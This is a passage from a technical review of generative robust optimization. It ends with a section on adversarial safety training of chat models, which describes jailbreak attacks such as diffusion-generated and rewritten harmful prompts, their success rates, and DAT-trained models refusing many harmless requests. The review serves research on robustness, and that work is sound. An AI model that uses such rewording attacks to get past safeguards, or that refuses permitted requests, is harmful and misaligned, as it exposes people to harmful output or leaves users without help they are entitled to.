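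Wen and colleagues' test case is a company that runs a large language model for its customers and must reserve computing capacity before it knows the demand. If it reserves too little, it has to reject requests or shorten answers. If it reserves too much, the idle capacity still uses about a third as much power as active capacity. They assume that the value of the service rises with the logarithm of the capacity, so a company that covers half the demand still gets 79% of the full value, before energy costs.

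The training data were 751 demand sequences from a conversational service on Microsoft's Azure platform in 2023. The seven test datasets covered the same service, its 2024 version, a service for writing code, and mixtures of these. Regret is the share of the best achievable net value that the company loses through imperfect forecasts.

| Training method | Average regret | Highest regret | Regret on the 2023 conversations |
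|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Learning | 0.164 | 0.314 | 0.052 |
| KL | 0.261 | 0.507 | 0.080 |
| Augmentation with missing values | 0.277 | 0.522 | 0.097 |
| Augmentation with Gaussian noise | 0.292 | 0.564 | 0.095 |
| Wasserstein | 0.335 | 0.689 | 0.068 |
| Decision training without robustness | 0.363 | 0.683 | 0.130 |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on all seven datasets. The Wasserstein method did slightly worse than non-robust training in the worst case, as one would expect if its adversary picks irrelevant distributions. But 3D-Learning also cut regret by 60% on new data from the same service and year, where there was almost no shift. As with electricity, part of the benefit may come from having more training data. The comparison leaves out P-DRO, DRAGEN and an ordinary diffusion model without an adversary, so it does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity set.

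Training the predictor for decisions also reduced regret less than using the adversary did. When Wen and colleagues kept the diffusion adversary but trained the predictor on ordinary forecasting error, regret was about 6% higher on average, though slightly lower on three of the seven datasets.

Average regret fell when the adversary could tune more of the 500 denoising steps, from 0.189 with the last 5 steps to 0.164 with the last 10 and 0.155 with the last 15. Within this range, tuning fewer steps saved computation but produced a worse predictor. Increasing the adversary's budget lowered regret up to about 0.03, and regret rose beyond that.

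Training took about 4,900 seconds and used 6.8 GB of GPU memory, compared with 2,100 seconds and less than 35 MB for the non-robust method. Running the trained predictor and choosing the capacity took the same time under every method.

Other researchers have used generators in decision problems without this constraint. In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Glisson, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used a diffusion model to build adversarial distributions for systems that make decisions in sequence. In *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues (2025) used generative models because the classical uncertainty sets used in planning include many unrealistic outcomes. In *Gen-DFL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also train a generator for decision-making,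 but Wen and colleagues describe the method's aim as limiting rare losses when the data distribution stays the same.

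## Stress-testing a black-box generator through its samples (GDRO)

Decisions often rest on scenarios from a generator that somebody else trained. A shop might sample tomorrow's possible sales to decide how much stock to order, or a robot might sample possible pedestrian paths to plan a route between them. If the generator is wrong, the scenarios will be wrong too. GAS-DRO is hard to apply here because it sets its limit on the generator's training loss. Computing that loss requires the training data and the generator's internal workings, but a black-box generator provides only samples.

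The training loss is also an average over all training contexts. A context is the information available at the time of the decision, such as the last ten days of sales. If an adversary's loss triples on 10 of 1,500 training days and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 1.3%, even though the scenarios for those 10 days may have become absurd. The limit then offers little protection against absurd scenarios if today resembles one of those days.

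In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin instead compare the adversary's samples with the nominal generator's samples in the current context. Their method, GDRO, solves

min over w of { max over ψ of E_{Q_ψ(·|x)} f(w, Y) }, with S( Q_ψ(·|x), P(·|x) ) ≤ ρ

Here x is the context, w is the decision, and f(w, Y) is the loss from w if the outcome is Y. P is the nominal generator, which stays frozen. The adversary is a second generator Q_ψ, usually with the same architecture, and S is the Sinkhorn divergence between the two output distributions.

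### Comparing two sets of samples

The Sinkhorn divergence is a smoothed version of the squared Wasserstein distance. It builds on the quantity

OT(P, Q) = min over π of { E_π ‖y − y′‖² + ε KL(π || P ⊗ Q) },

where π is a transport plan and P ⊗ Q is the plan that pairs points at random. The KL term favours plans close to random pairing, and ε sets its strength. With ε above zero, a fast algorithm can find the best plan by repeatedly rescaling a table of weights. The result also changes smoothly as the samples move, so the adversary can follow its gradient.

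Smoothing alone would introduce a bias. Let P put half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and set ε = 1. Then OT(P, P) is 0.38, because the best plan sends some mass to the wrong point. A distribution Q with all its probability at 0.5 has OT(P, Q) = 0.25, so it would count as closer to P than P itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting each distribution's comparison with itself:

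S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½ OT(P, P) − ½ OT(Q, Q)

The corrected divergence is 0 between P and itself and 0.06 between P and Q. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) proved in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that, on a bounded region, this divergence is zero only for identical distributions.

As ε approaches zero, S approaches the squared Wasserstein distance, which is 0.25 in this example, but as ε grows, S approaches the squared difference between the two means, which is zero here. A large ε would therefore let the adversary spread out the scenarios with almost no increase in S.

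A very small ε makes the divergence hard to estimate. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) compares how fast the estimation error shrinks as the number of samples, n, grows. For plain optimal transport in d dimensions, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many samples. For the smoothed version, it shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as many, but the constant in front grows as ε falls. A bound in *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) suggests this constant could include a factor of about 10 trillion for data that fit in a region one unit across, with d = 20 and ε = 0.05. The GDRO experiments use 8 to 128 samples for each comparison, so the faster rate offers little assurance that their estimates are accurate.

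### Searching for the worst generator

GDRO works as follows in a given context:

1. Draw a batch of nominal scenarios, and fix the random noise from which the adversary will generate its own.
2. Hold the decision fixed and take several gradient steps on ψ to raise the average cost minus μ(S − ρ).
3. Raise the multiplier μ if S exceeds the budget ρ, and lower it otherwise. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
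4. Change the decision slightly to lower its average cost under the adversaries just found, then return to step 2.

The output is the average of the decisions from all rounds. The user can store the nominal scenarios, so a slow or compute-intensive generator only has to run once per decision. Gradients pass through the adversary but not through the nominal generator.

The user still has to supply an adversary that can come within ρ of the nominal samples. This is easy if the nominal generator's architecture and weights are available. If they aren't, the user has to choose and train another network. In all of Zhang, Li and Jin's experiments, the adversary had the same architecture as the nominal generator, so they did not test the case where the user has only samples.

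### How much the adversary can raise the cost

Suppose that the cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in the outcome. With M samples from each generator, any adversary within the budget satisfies

|average cost under the adversary − average nominal cost| ≤ L √(ρ + ε log M)

The proof first bounds the change in average cost by L times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of samples. It then compares the squared distance with S. The optimal unsmoothed plan pairs each of the M points with one partner, and its KL divergence from random pairing is log M, so smoothing changes the result by at most ε log M.

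For a shop that loses 20 on each unit of unmet demand and 2 on each unsold unit, L is 20. With ρ = 4, ε = 0.05 and 128 samples, ε log M is 0.24. The bound is then 20 × √4.24, or about 41, so an order that costs 60 on average in the nominal scenarios can cost at most about 101 under the adversary. GAS-DRO has no comparable limit, because the inclusive KL divergence does not depend on how far the adversary moves its extra mass.

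The bound is loose when there are many products. One experiment has 20 products with these costs, so L is 20√20, or about 89. Its budgets range from 38 to 75, so the bound ranges from about 550 to 780, while the average daily cost is about 1,200. According to a comment in PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss*, GeomLoss, the software that computes GDRO's divergences, halves the squared distance. If the experiments kept that default, each budget must be doubled in the formula, and the bound rises to between 780 and 1,100.

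Zhang, Li and Jin also prove convergence, under stronger assumptions. The generators' outputs and the optimal multiplier must be bounded, and the cost must be convex in the decision. The most important assumption, also made in GAS-DRO's proof, is that step 2 finds the exact best response to the current decision and multiplier. Gradient ascent can instead stop at a local maximum. The estimated worst case is then too low, and the average shortfall adds to the theorem's error bound.

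Even with an exact maximizer, the guarantee is weak. Most of its error terms vanish as the number of steps grows, but 2L√(ρ + ε log M) remains. The best decision for the nominal scenarios is already at most that much worse than the best robust one, because moving from the nominal scenarios to the worst case changes any decision's objective value by at most L√(ρ + ε log M). The theorem therefore does not show that GDRO improves on ignoring the adversary, and the evidence for GDRO is mainly experimental. Zhang, Li and Jin note that the remaining term comes from their proof and may not reflect how the algorithm behaves.

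### Ordering stock before demand is known

Two of the experiments are newsvendor problems, like Scarf's, where running out of stock less often can be a sign of pessimism. Let s be the chance that demand exceeds the order. One more unit saves 20 with probability s and wastes 2 otherwise, so it is worth ordering as long as 20s exceeds 2(1 − s). Under the best policy, a shop therefore runs out 2/22, or 9.1%, of the time. A shop that runs out much less often is paying for too many unsold goods.

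The first experiment uses artificial demand for 20 products. In rare contexts, which make up about a tenth of the total, demand has a 10% chance of jumping to a much higher level. The nominal generator is a VAE that takes the context as input. Regret is the extra cost compared with a policy that uses the true demand distribution.

| Method | Regret, frequent contexts | Regret, rare contexts | Average order, rare contexts | Stockouts, rare contexts |
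|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 13.55 | 22.63 | 26.50 | 12.4% |
| KL reweighting | 28.44 | 26.63 | 28.25 | 10.1% |
| Wasserstein | 13.74 | 18.41 | 27.03 | 11.7% |
| GAS-DRO | 8.22 | 15.89 | 26.75 | 11.8% |
| GDRO | 6.63 | 9.01 | 27.26 | 10.7% |
| True distribution known | 0 | 0 | 28.35 | 8.4% |

GDRO cut regret in rare contexts by 60%, but total cost there fell by only 2.5%, from 537 to 523. KL reweighting ordered almost the right quantity on average but had the highest regret, so its extra stock must have gone to the wrong products or contexts. The results for rare contexts probably come from about 20 of the 200 test contexts, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

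The second experiment uses M5, a public dataset of retail sales. Zhang, Li and Jin chose 20 products that sold almost every day, because long runs of zeros would have made the generator unstable. The nominal generator, a VAE combined with a recurrent network, forecasts the next day's demand from the previous ten days. Each unit of unmet demand costs 20, and each unsold unit costs 2.

| Method | Average cost | Average order per product | Stockouts | Average cost on the worst 5% of days |
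|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1,230 | 64.6 | 10.9% | 3,441 |
| KL reweighting | 1,459 | 71.3 | 10.7% | 3,102 |
| Wasserstein | 1,213 | 66.4 | 9.4% | 3,094 |
| GAS-DRO | 1,712 | 86.4 | 1.9% | 2,859 |
| GDRO | 1,203 | 67.1 | 8.4% | 3,035 |

GAS-DRO ran out of stock least often and did best on the worst days, but it had the highest average cost. It ordered about 22 more units of each product than the nominal policy. Those extra units would cost 872 a day if none sold. Savings from fewer shortages offset only part of this, so the average cost rose by 482.

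This comparison may be unfair to GAS-DRO. The other three methods got a larger budget on days that followed a costly period and a smaller one on quiet days, while GAS-DRO's budget was the same every day. The paper lists that budget as 0.80 times the nominal generator's training loss. If this were a cap on the loss, even the nominal generator would exceed it, so it presumably means an allowed increase of 80%. A budget that high would help explain the large orders.

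GDRO's advantage on the retail data was small. Its average cost was 2.2% below the nominal policy's and 0.8% below that of the Wasserstein method, which moves the scenarios freely. Limiting the adversary to a generator's outputs made little difference in this task, perhaps because a slightly higher or lower demand figure is usually still possible.

### Steering a robot among pedestrians

Pedestrian paths have much more structure than demand figures because people walk at limited speeds, rarely turn sharply and avoid one another. For the third experiment, Zhang, Li and Jin used SocialGAN, a pretrained GAN that takes 8 frames of pedestrians' movements and generates the next 12, but provides no likelihoods. A simulated robot must fix its speed and direction for each of the 12 steps before the pedestrians move. A real robot would replan along the way, which might narrow the differences between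 methods.

The researchers took 50 real scenes and gave the robot four start-goal pairs in each. They kept only tasks in which SocialGAN predicted that a straight route would probably lead to a collision. Coming within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian's real path counts as a collision, and coming within 0.8 metres counts as a near miss. The robot has arrived when it is within 0.25 metres of the goal.

| Method | Collisions, out of 200 | Near misses | Arrivals | Average closest distance to a pedestrian |
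|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 22 | 106 | 200 | 0.80 m |
| KL reweighting | 14 | 90 | 200 | 0.85 m |
| GDRO | 11 | 55 | 195 | 0.93 m |
| Free Wasserstein perturbation | 34 | 72 | 142 | 1.02 m |

The free Wasserstein adversary made the robot more cautious but less safe. It moves each position on a predicted path separately, so it can bend a path into the robot's way even if nobody would walk like that. The robot then swerves to avoid people who will not be there. These detours kept it farther from pedestrians on average, but they sometimes led it into the path of a real one, and 58 of the plans missed the goal. GDRO's adversary must produce its paths with a SocialGAN network, which generates all the steps of a path together.

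Zhang, Li and Jin illustrate this explanation with one scene but do not measure how realistic either adversary's paths were. The scoring also contributes to the difference, because it stops when the robot arrives, so a plan that never arrives has more time to collide. GDRO had only three fewer collisions than KL reweighting, which could be chance, particularly as the 200 tasks come from 50 scenes. The drop in near misses, from 90 to 55, is more convincing.

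SocialGAN's outputs are not always realistic. Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, report that such models often predict pedestrians who collide with each other. They also describe SocialGAN as collapsing to a single mode of behaviour, so it misses other ways people might move. An adversary that stays close to SocialGAN can inherit both faults.

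### A distance limit and a generator-family limit

The robot experiment compares two ways of limiting an adversary. One uses only a distance, as do FlowDRO and the transport maps in *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift*. *Generative Neural Networks for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Hypothesis Testing* similarly uses networks to generate the worst distributions within a Sinkhorn budget. In these methods, the network is only a tool for solving the problem, so a better network comes closer to the worst distribution the distance allows, whether or not that distribution is realistic.

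GDRO also limits the family of generators, so the adversary can choose only distributions that its network can produce, however well the optimizer works.

How much this helps depends on what the architecture rules out. For the two sensors that always agree, suppose the generator turns noise z into the readings (az, bz). Training on real data gives a = b = 1. The adversary can then choose a = 2 and b = 1, which makes the sensors disagree but stays within the family. A generator with a single weight, which produces (az, az), would always make them agree. The adversary changes the weights, which are where a network stores what it has learned, although Zhang, Li and Jin say that GDRO preserves the simulator's learned structure.

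Some of the realism must therefore come from the Sinkhorn budget and from small updates. In the robot experiment, the adversary's learning rate was one millionth. The paper does not report how much of the budget the adversary used, and it does not test a more flexible network or a faster learning rate, so it is unclear how much the family limit contributes.

### Perturbing the generator's own weights

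Earlier in 2026, two of the same researchers had proposed a simpler limit. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, let the adversary change the learned generator's parameters by at most a fixed amount:

min over w of { max over ‖ψ − ψ₀‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ f(w, G_ψ(zᵢ, x)) }

Here ψ₀ are the learned parameters, and G_ψ turns random noise zᵢ into a scenario. Sampler-Robust Optimization (SRO) therefore favours decisions whose cost stays low when the generator changes slightly. For small budgets, the adversary takes a single step of length ρ from ψ₀ in the direction that raises the cost fastest. For larger budgets, SRO alternates between updating the adversary and the decision, with a much smaller step size for the adversary to keep training stable.

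SRO needs no likelihoods or training data, but it needs gradients with respect to the generator's weights, so it cannot use a generator that only returns samples.

A distance between weights is also hard to interpret. Suppose a generator computes abz from noise z. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 produce identical samples, but raising b by 0.3 changes the output from z to 1.3z with the first pair and to 4z with the second. The same budget can therefore allow very different scenarios. GDRO avoids this problem by comparing outputs.

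SRO comes with a certificate, which rests on a coverage condition: some generator within the budget must reproduce the true distribution exactly in the current context. Under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, with high probability and for every decision w,

true expected cost of w ≤ worst average cost of w on the N samples + e − m

The term e accounts for the error from using a finite number of samples. The term m is the smallest amount, over all decisions, by which the worst expected cost exceeds the true expected cost. Suppose the cost changes by at most 1 per unit of noise, a grid of a million decisions represents all the options closely enough, and the required confidence is 95%. With 1,000 samples, e is then about 0.18. If m is at least as large as e, the worst average cost is itself an upper bound on the true expected cost.

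The number of weights in the generator does not appear in e because, for each decision, the proof only has to show that the sample average is accurate for one generator, the one with the highest expected cost. The maximum over all generators on the same samples is at least as high. The improvement from a larger m has a drawback, because the worst case then already overstates the true cost by more. Users also cannot calculate m without knowing the true distribution.

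Zhang and Li tested SRO on investment portfolios. They trained a GAN on the daily returns of 20 American stocks and treated its distribution as the true one. They then generated an artificial history from this GAN, trained a new GAN on part of that history, and used the new GAN to choose portfolios. Utility is the average return minus a penalty for large returns in either direction, so higher is better. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

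| Portfolio | Utility predicted when choosing | True utility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0103 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 6.3% |
| SRO | 0.0028 | 0.0045 | 0.46 | 3.9% |

The nominal method predicted more than twice the utility its portfolios achieved. SRO's prediction for its portfolios was, on average, lower than their true utility, as a cautious estimate should be. But the two methods' portfolios had almost the same true utility, so SRO reduced risk without improving the quantity it was designed to protect.

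With real data, each run used 10 stocks drawn at random from a list of 50. SRO reduced the average loss on the worst 5% of days from 4.2% to 3.0%, and the largest peak-to-trough fall from 14.8% to 10.2%. Its average daily return was 0.057%, compared with 0.051% for the nominal method, but this difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. All the runs used the same 100 test days, so they do not show how SRO would do in a different market. Zhang and Li compared SRO only with the nominal method. It would have been useful to compare it with spreading the money equally over the ten stocks, which might also have reduced the risk.

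They also left out one of the 20 real-data runs because its GAN failed a check for collapsed or otherwise faulty output. The results therefore apply to generators that already work reasonably well.

### Outcomes that the generator family cannot produce

The coverage condition is that the generator family contains the true distribution. GDRO can run without this assumption, but it too never tests a decision against outcomes that its adversary's network cannot generate, which may include financial crashes. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that GANs, VAEs and diffusion models that start from Gaussian noise produce only light-tailed distributions, in which values become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. In a bell curve, if 1 in 100 values lies beyond some distance from the mean, only about 1 in 4 million lies beyond twice that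 distance. In a heavy-tailed distribution, 1 in 200 might lie beyond twice that distance.

This happens because ordinary neural networks have a limited slope, so they can stretch the noise only by a limited factor. More training data or a larger network does not remove this limit, although a steeper network can imitate a heavy tail over a wider range. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) applies the same argument to standard normalizing flows. If the noise is bounded, the generator's outputs are bounded too. In an experiment in *Pareto GAN* (2021), a GAN trained on very heavy-tailed data never produced a value beyond ±15.

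Tam and Dunson also trained a GAN on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices, from 2008 to 2024. The GAN reproduced the correlation between the indices well, but its returns were much less extreme than the real ones.

SRO's certificate assumes Gaussian noise and generators with a limited slope, so its coverage condition can hold only if the true returns are light-tailed. Before training, Zhang and Li also replaced every daily return beyond ±10% with 10% or −10%, which stabilized the GAN but removed the size of the worst crashes from its data. A single layer can further restrict a generator's output. According to the formula in their paper, the GAN's last layer cannot produce any return below the historical average. If the generator matched that formula, no adversary could use it to test a portfolio against a falling market, whatever the adversary's budget. The losses in their simulated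 market suggest that the actual network differed from the formula.

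## Adversarial training of chat models on prompts from a diffusion language model

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can word the same request in many ways. Adversarial training usually starts from a fixed list of harmful prompts and searches for small changes that make the model comply. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this leaves models open to ordinary rewordings, such as a translation or a change of tense, because the list covers too few of the prompts people might write. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), adds prompts from a diffusion language model to the list. DAT keeps this generator fixed, whereas GAS-DRO trains its generator to raise the predictor's loss.

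The approach has a precedent in image classification. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used diffusion-generated images in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against attacks that make small changes to pixels reached 70.7%, 4.6 points above the previous best.

### Likely prompts and worst-case perturbations

DAT's generator is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). LLaDA learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the rest of the text, and it writes by starting with hidden tokens and gradually filling them in. Because it can use the text on both sides of a gap, it can produce a prompt that fits a given response, whereas an ordinary chat model works only from prompt to response. DAT therefore uses LLaDA to approximate the joint distribution of prompts and responses.

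Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. For each one, LLaDA generated 1,000 prompts to fit a response that the chat model should never give. The researchers ran the chat model on all of them, had an automatic judge score its responses for harmfulness, and kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in total. The training problem is then

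min over θ of E_y E_{x ~ G(·|y)} { max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) } + λ E_b KL( p₀(·|b) || p_θ(·|b) )

In this formula, y is a harmful response, G is the diffusion model, and x is a prompt. The loss L is high when the chat model gives a high probability to y or a low probability to a refusal. In the last term, b is a harmless prompt and p₀ is the chat model before this training, so λ sets how strongly DAT preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

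The average over G keeps the prompts realistic by giving more weight to those that could plausibly come before y, while the maximum over δ makes them difficult. δ is a change to the embeddings, which are the vectors a chat model converts tokens into before processing them. The search for δ can follow a gradient, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) found to be orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text.

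The changed vectors usually match no real words, much as pixel-space adversarial images leave the data manifold. Training on them can still help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its error under attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger.

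Hu and colleagues set the limit on the size of δ so high that it has no practical effect. Instead, they restrict the search to 20 gradient steps for one chat model and 40 for the other. Limiting the number of steps, like slowing the adversary's learning in P-DRO, makes it hard to say exactly which perturbations the model should withstand.

### A guarantee that depends on the generator

Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, then

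|average worst-case loss on real prompts − average worst-case loss on prompts from G| ≤ 2Mε

ε is the average total variation distance between G's prompts and real ones for the same response. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions, and it is at most 1. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. Nobody knows ε for real prompts, and for whole texts it could be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative.

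The theorem also concerns unfiltered samples, but DAT keeps only 1.6% of them. If the filter picked the top 1.6% of G's distribution, the total variation distance between the filtered and unfiltered prompts would be 0.984.

The filter therefore also adds difficulty. In DRO terms, it resembles an adversary that reweights the sample once, before training. The KL divergence of the kept prompts from the full sample is log(1,000/16), or 4.1 nats, well above P-DRO's cutoff of 2.3.

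### Results on two chat models

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on two small open-weight chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using five kinds of attack and 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. An attack succeeds on a behaviour if any of its attempts, often about 1,000, produces a response that the judge rates as harmful. The researchers measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives percentages for Llama.

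| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Diffusion-generated prompts succeed | Best of the other four attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 98 | 99 | 66.0 |
| Perturbations of fixed prompts | 88 | 88 | 13 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 77 | 4 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 36 | 32 | 8 | 46.4 |

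*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines embedding perturbations with actual adversarial prompts. With each of two other defences, which work on the model's deeper internal representations, at least one attack succeeded against Llama on 94% of the behaviours. On Qwen, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of the behaviours with DAT, compared with 75% with MixAT and 93% with perturbations of fixed prompts.

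Neither part of DAT was enough on its own. Training with perturbations on a fixed list of prompts gave the model little protection against diffusion-generated prompts, and training on diffusion-generated prompts without perturbations left it vulnerable to another attack.

DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the diffusion-generated test prompts, which LLaDA produced by the same method as DAT's training prompts, though for different behaviours. The other four attacks each succeeded on at most 4% of the behaviours against MixAT and at most 8% against DAT. As in the tests by Wong and Kolter, the evaluation favours the method trained with the generator that also produced the test examples. None of the five attacks consists of translations or changes of tense, the examples that motivated DAT. Prompts from a different generator, or a collection of human rewordings, would be a fairer test of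 whether DAT covers the real distribution better.

More varied training data did help against LLaDA's prompts. Increasing the number of different training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of these attacks on Llama from 54% to 22%, and Llama still answered around 40% of harmless requests.

Hu and colleagues also compared the 16 best of the 1,000 samples with the 16 worst. Training on the best samples gave 78% robustness to diffusion-generated prompts, and training on the worst gave 39%, at equal willingness to answer harmless requests. Even a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. They conclude that the generator must faithfully represent the harmful part of the distribution. But "best" means most effective against the original chat model, so the comparison varies difficulty rather than realism. Training on a natural prompt that the model already refuses would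 improve its robustness little.

DAT adds no computation after training, but preparing the data takes a lot of it. Generating 100,000 prompts with 64 denoising steps each, the number that a later replication used, takes 6.4 million passes through LLaDA, and the chat model must then answer every prompt. Training for six epochs on the 1,600 selected prompts adds about 192,000 perturbation steps for Llama and 384,000 for Qwen. Developers can reuse the samples for another chat model, but they have to repeat the filtering.

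### A retest with a stronger rewriting attack

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) retested the released DAT models. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of the behaviours for Llama (originally 36%) and 44% for Qwen (originally 18%). Most results were close to the originals, except for one attack in which another language model rewrites the request. The paper used a much stronger version of this attack, which succeeded on 38% of the behaviours for Llama (originally 8%) and 35% for Qwen (originally 0%).

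They also attacked the DAT version of Qwen on the 100 behaviours from its own training set. Out of about 228,000 attempts, 144 succeeded, 130 from the rewriting attack and 14 from diffusion-generated prompts. These successes covered 49 of the behaviours. DAT greatly reduced the weakness to rewording, but the model still failed on some rewordings of requests it had trained on, so LLaDA's samples did not fully cover that weakness.

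### Refusing harmless requests

DAT hardly affected general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Llama scored 63.9% with DAT and 63.8% without it, and Qwen scored 77.3% with DAT and 78.9% without it. The largest loss was on a set of easy science questions, where Qwen's score fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

Multiple-choice tests do not measure how often a model refuses requests. In the original XSTest results, the share of harmless requests that Qwen answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% after DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a similar fall, from 84% to 50%. They also broke the refusals down by type, with 25 requests in each. The DAT version refused 88% of requests that mentioned something dangerous in a safe context, compared with 12% for the original model. It also refused 76% of requests for definitions and 56% of questions about historical events, while the original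 model refused none of either type.

Refusing harmless requests is the chat-model form of over-conservatism, but the wider range of prompts doesn't seem to be the main cause. The Llama models trained with DAT and with ordinary perturbation training both answered 46.4% of harmless requests. On Qwen, though, the share was 8 percentage points lower with DAT.

The way DAT trains refusals may contribute. In 100,000 sampled responses to harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen gave the same response 99.7% of the time, while the original model almost never repeated itself. DAT trains on a fixed refusal for each prompt, so varying the prompts does not make the responses more diverse. It also does little to train the model to stop a harmful response it has already begun. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this on Qwen, the DAT version rarely switched to a clear refusal, although it usually produced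 broken text rather than harmful help.

### How DAT differs from DRO

DAT averages over the selected prompts and maximizes only over the perturbation δ of each one. If δ were strictly bounded, this would be DRO with the selected prompts as the nominal distribution and an infinite-order Wasserstein budget measured between embeddings. Under that budget, the adversary could not make one kind of prompt more common.

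In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) instead keep the existing prompts. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to prompts with higher losses after perturbation, using an exponential tilt within an exclusive KL budget. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of a set of simple harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the average success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. In tests on Mistral, a KL budget of about 0.1 worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger budgets put too much weight on a few prompts with high losses.

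DAT gives every selected prompt the same weight, however high its loss. This is safer than the tilt if the high-loss prompts are garbled, but worse if they represent a rare wording that still defeats the model. Applying WARDEN's weights to DAT's prompts might recover the rare wording but would also emphasize the garbled prompts.

A fixed generator should make training more stable. It can't drift towards nonsense as the chat model improves, and DAT, unlike P-DRO, has no second network to update during training. Developers can inspect DAT's prompts before training starts. The search for δ starts over for each prompt, so a bad perturbation does not affect later ones. But Hu and colleagues did not test a version with a trained generator, so it is unknown how much stability the fixed one adds.

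The disadvantage is that the prompts stop adapting. The filter picks prompts that work on the original chat model, and these may no longer work halfway through training. *CHASE* (2026) instead trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Training against its prompts gave broader robustness than training on fixed attack templates, but the chat model then refused many harmless requests involving fiction or role-play.

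Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, ASD, searches for new successful attacks on the current model in each round. It then trains the model to continue its own responses as it would if given the plain request. The table gives percentages from their tests.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | 44 | 35 | 50.0 |
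| Qwen, ASD | 14 | 3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, DAT followed by ASD | 1 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Llama, DAT | 47 | 38 | 42.4 |
| Llama, ASD | 8 | 0 | 44.0 |

ASD was more robust on both models. It refused many more harmless requests on Qwen but slightly fewer on Llama. The comparison favours ASD because it trained on successful examples of the same kinds of attack used in the test, including the rewriting attack. ASD also changes how the model learns to refuse, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test it with a fixed set of prompts, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from updating the prompts.

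### Gaps in what the generator supplies

LLaDA can supply only the kinds of prompt that it is reasonably likely to generate. If one in 10,000 of its prompts for some behaviour uses a particular unusual wording, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If one does appear, it must still rank among the 16 most effective to reach the training set.

LLaDA's developers closely followed the data practices of existing language models. Wordings rare in the chat model's training data may therefore be rare in LLaDA's too, so DAT could be least likely to supply the kinds of prompts on which the chat model has had the least training.

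*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that LLaDA's training optimizes a bound on the likelihood, so, as with other diffusion models, it does not rule out occasional nonsensical samples. In the sets that Akhondzadeh and colleagues generated by the same method, 97–98% of the prompts for each behaviour were distinct, but just over 1% were blank. DAT's filter should remove blank prompts, but it relies on an automatic judge. If the judge wrongly rates a response as harmful, a harmless prompt can enter the training set, and DAT will teach the model to refuse it.

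DAT also trains on sequences of at most 128 tokens, which excludes long documents and extended conversations. Its embedding perturbations change a prompt's tokens without adding new ones.
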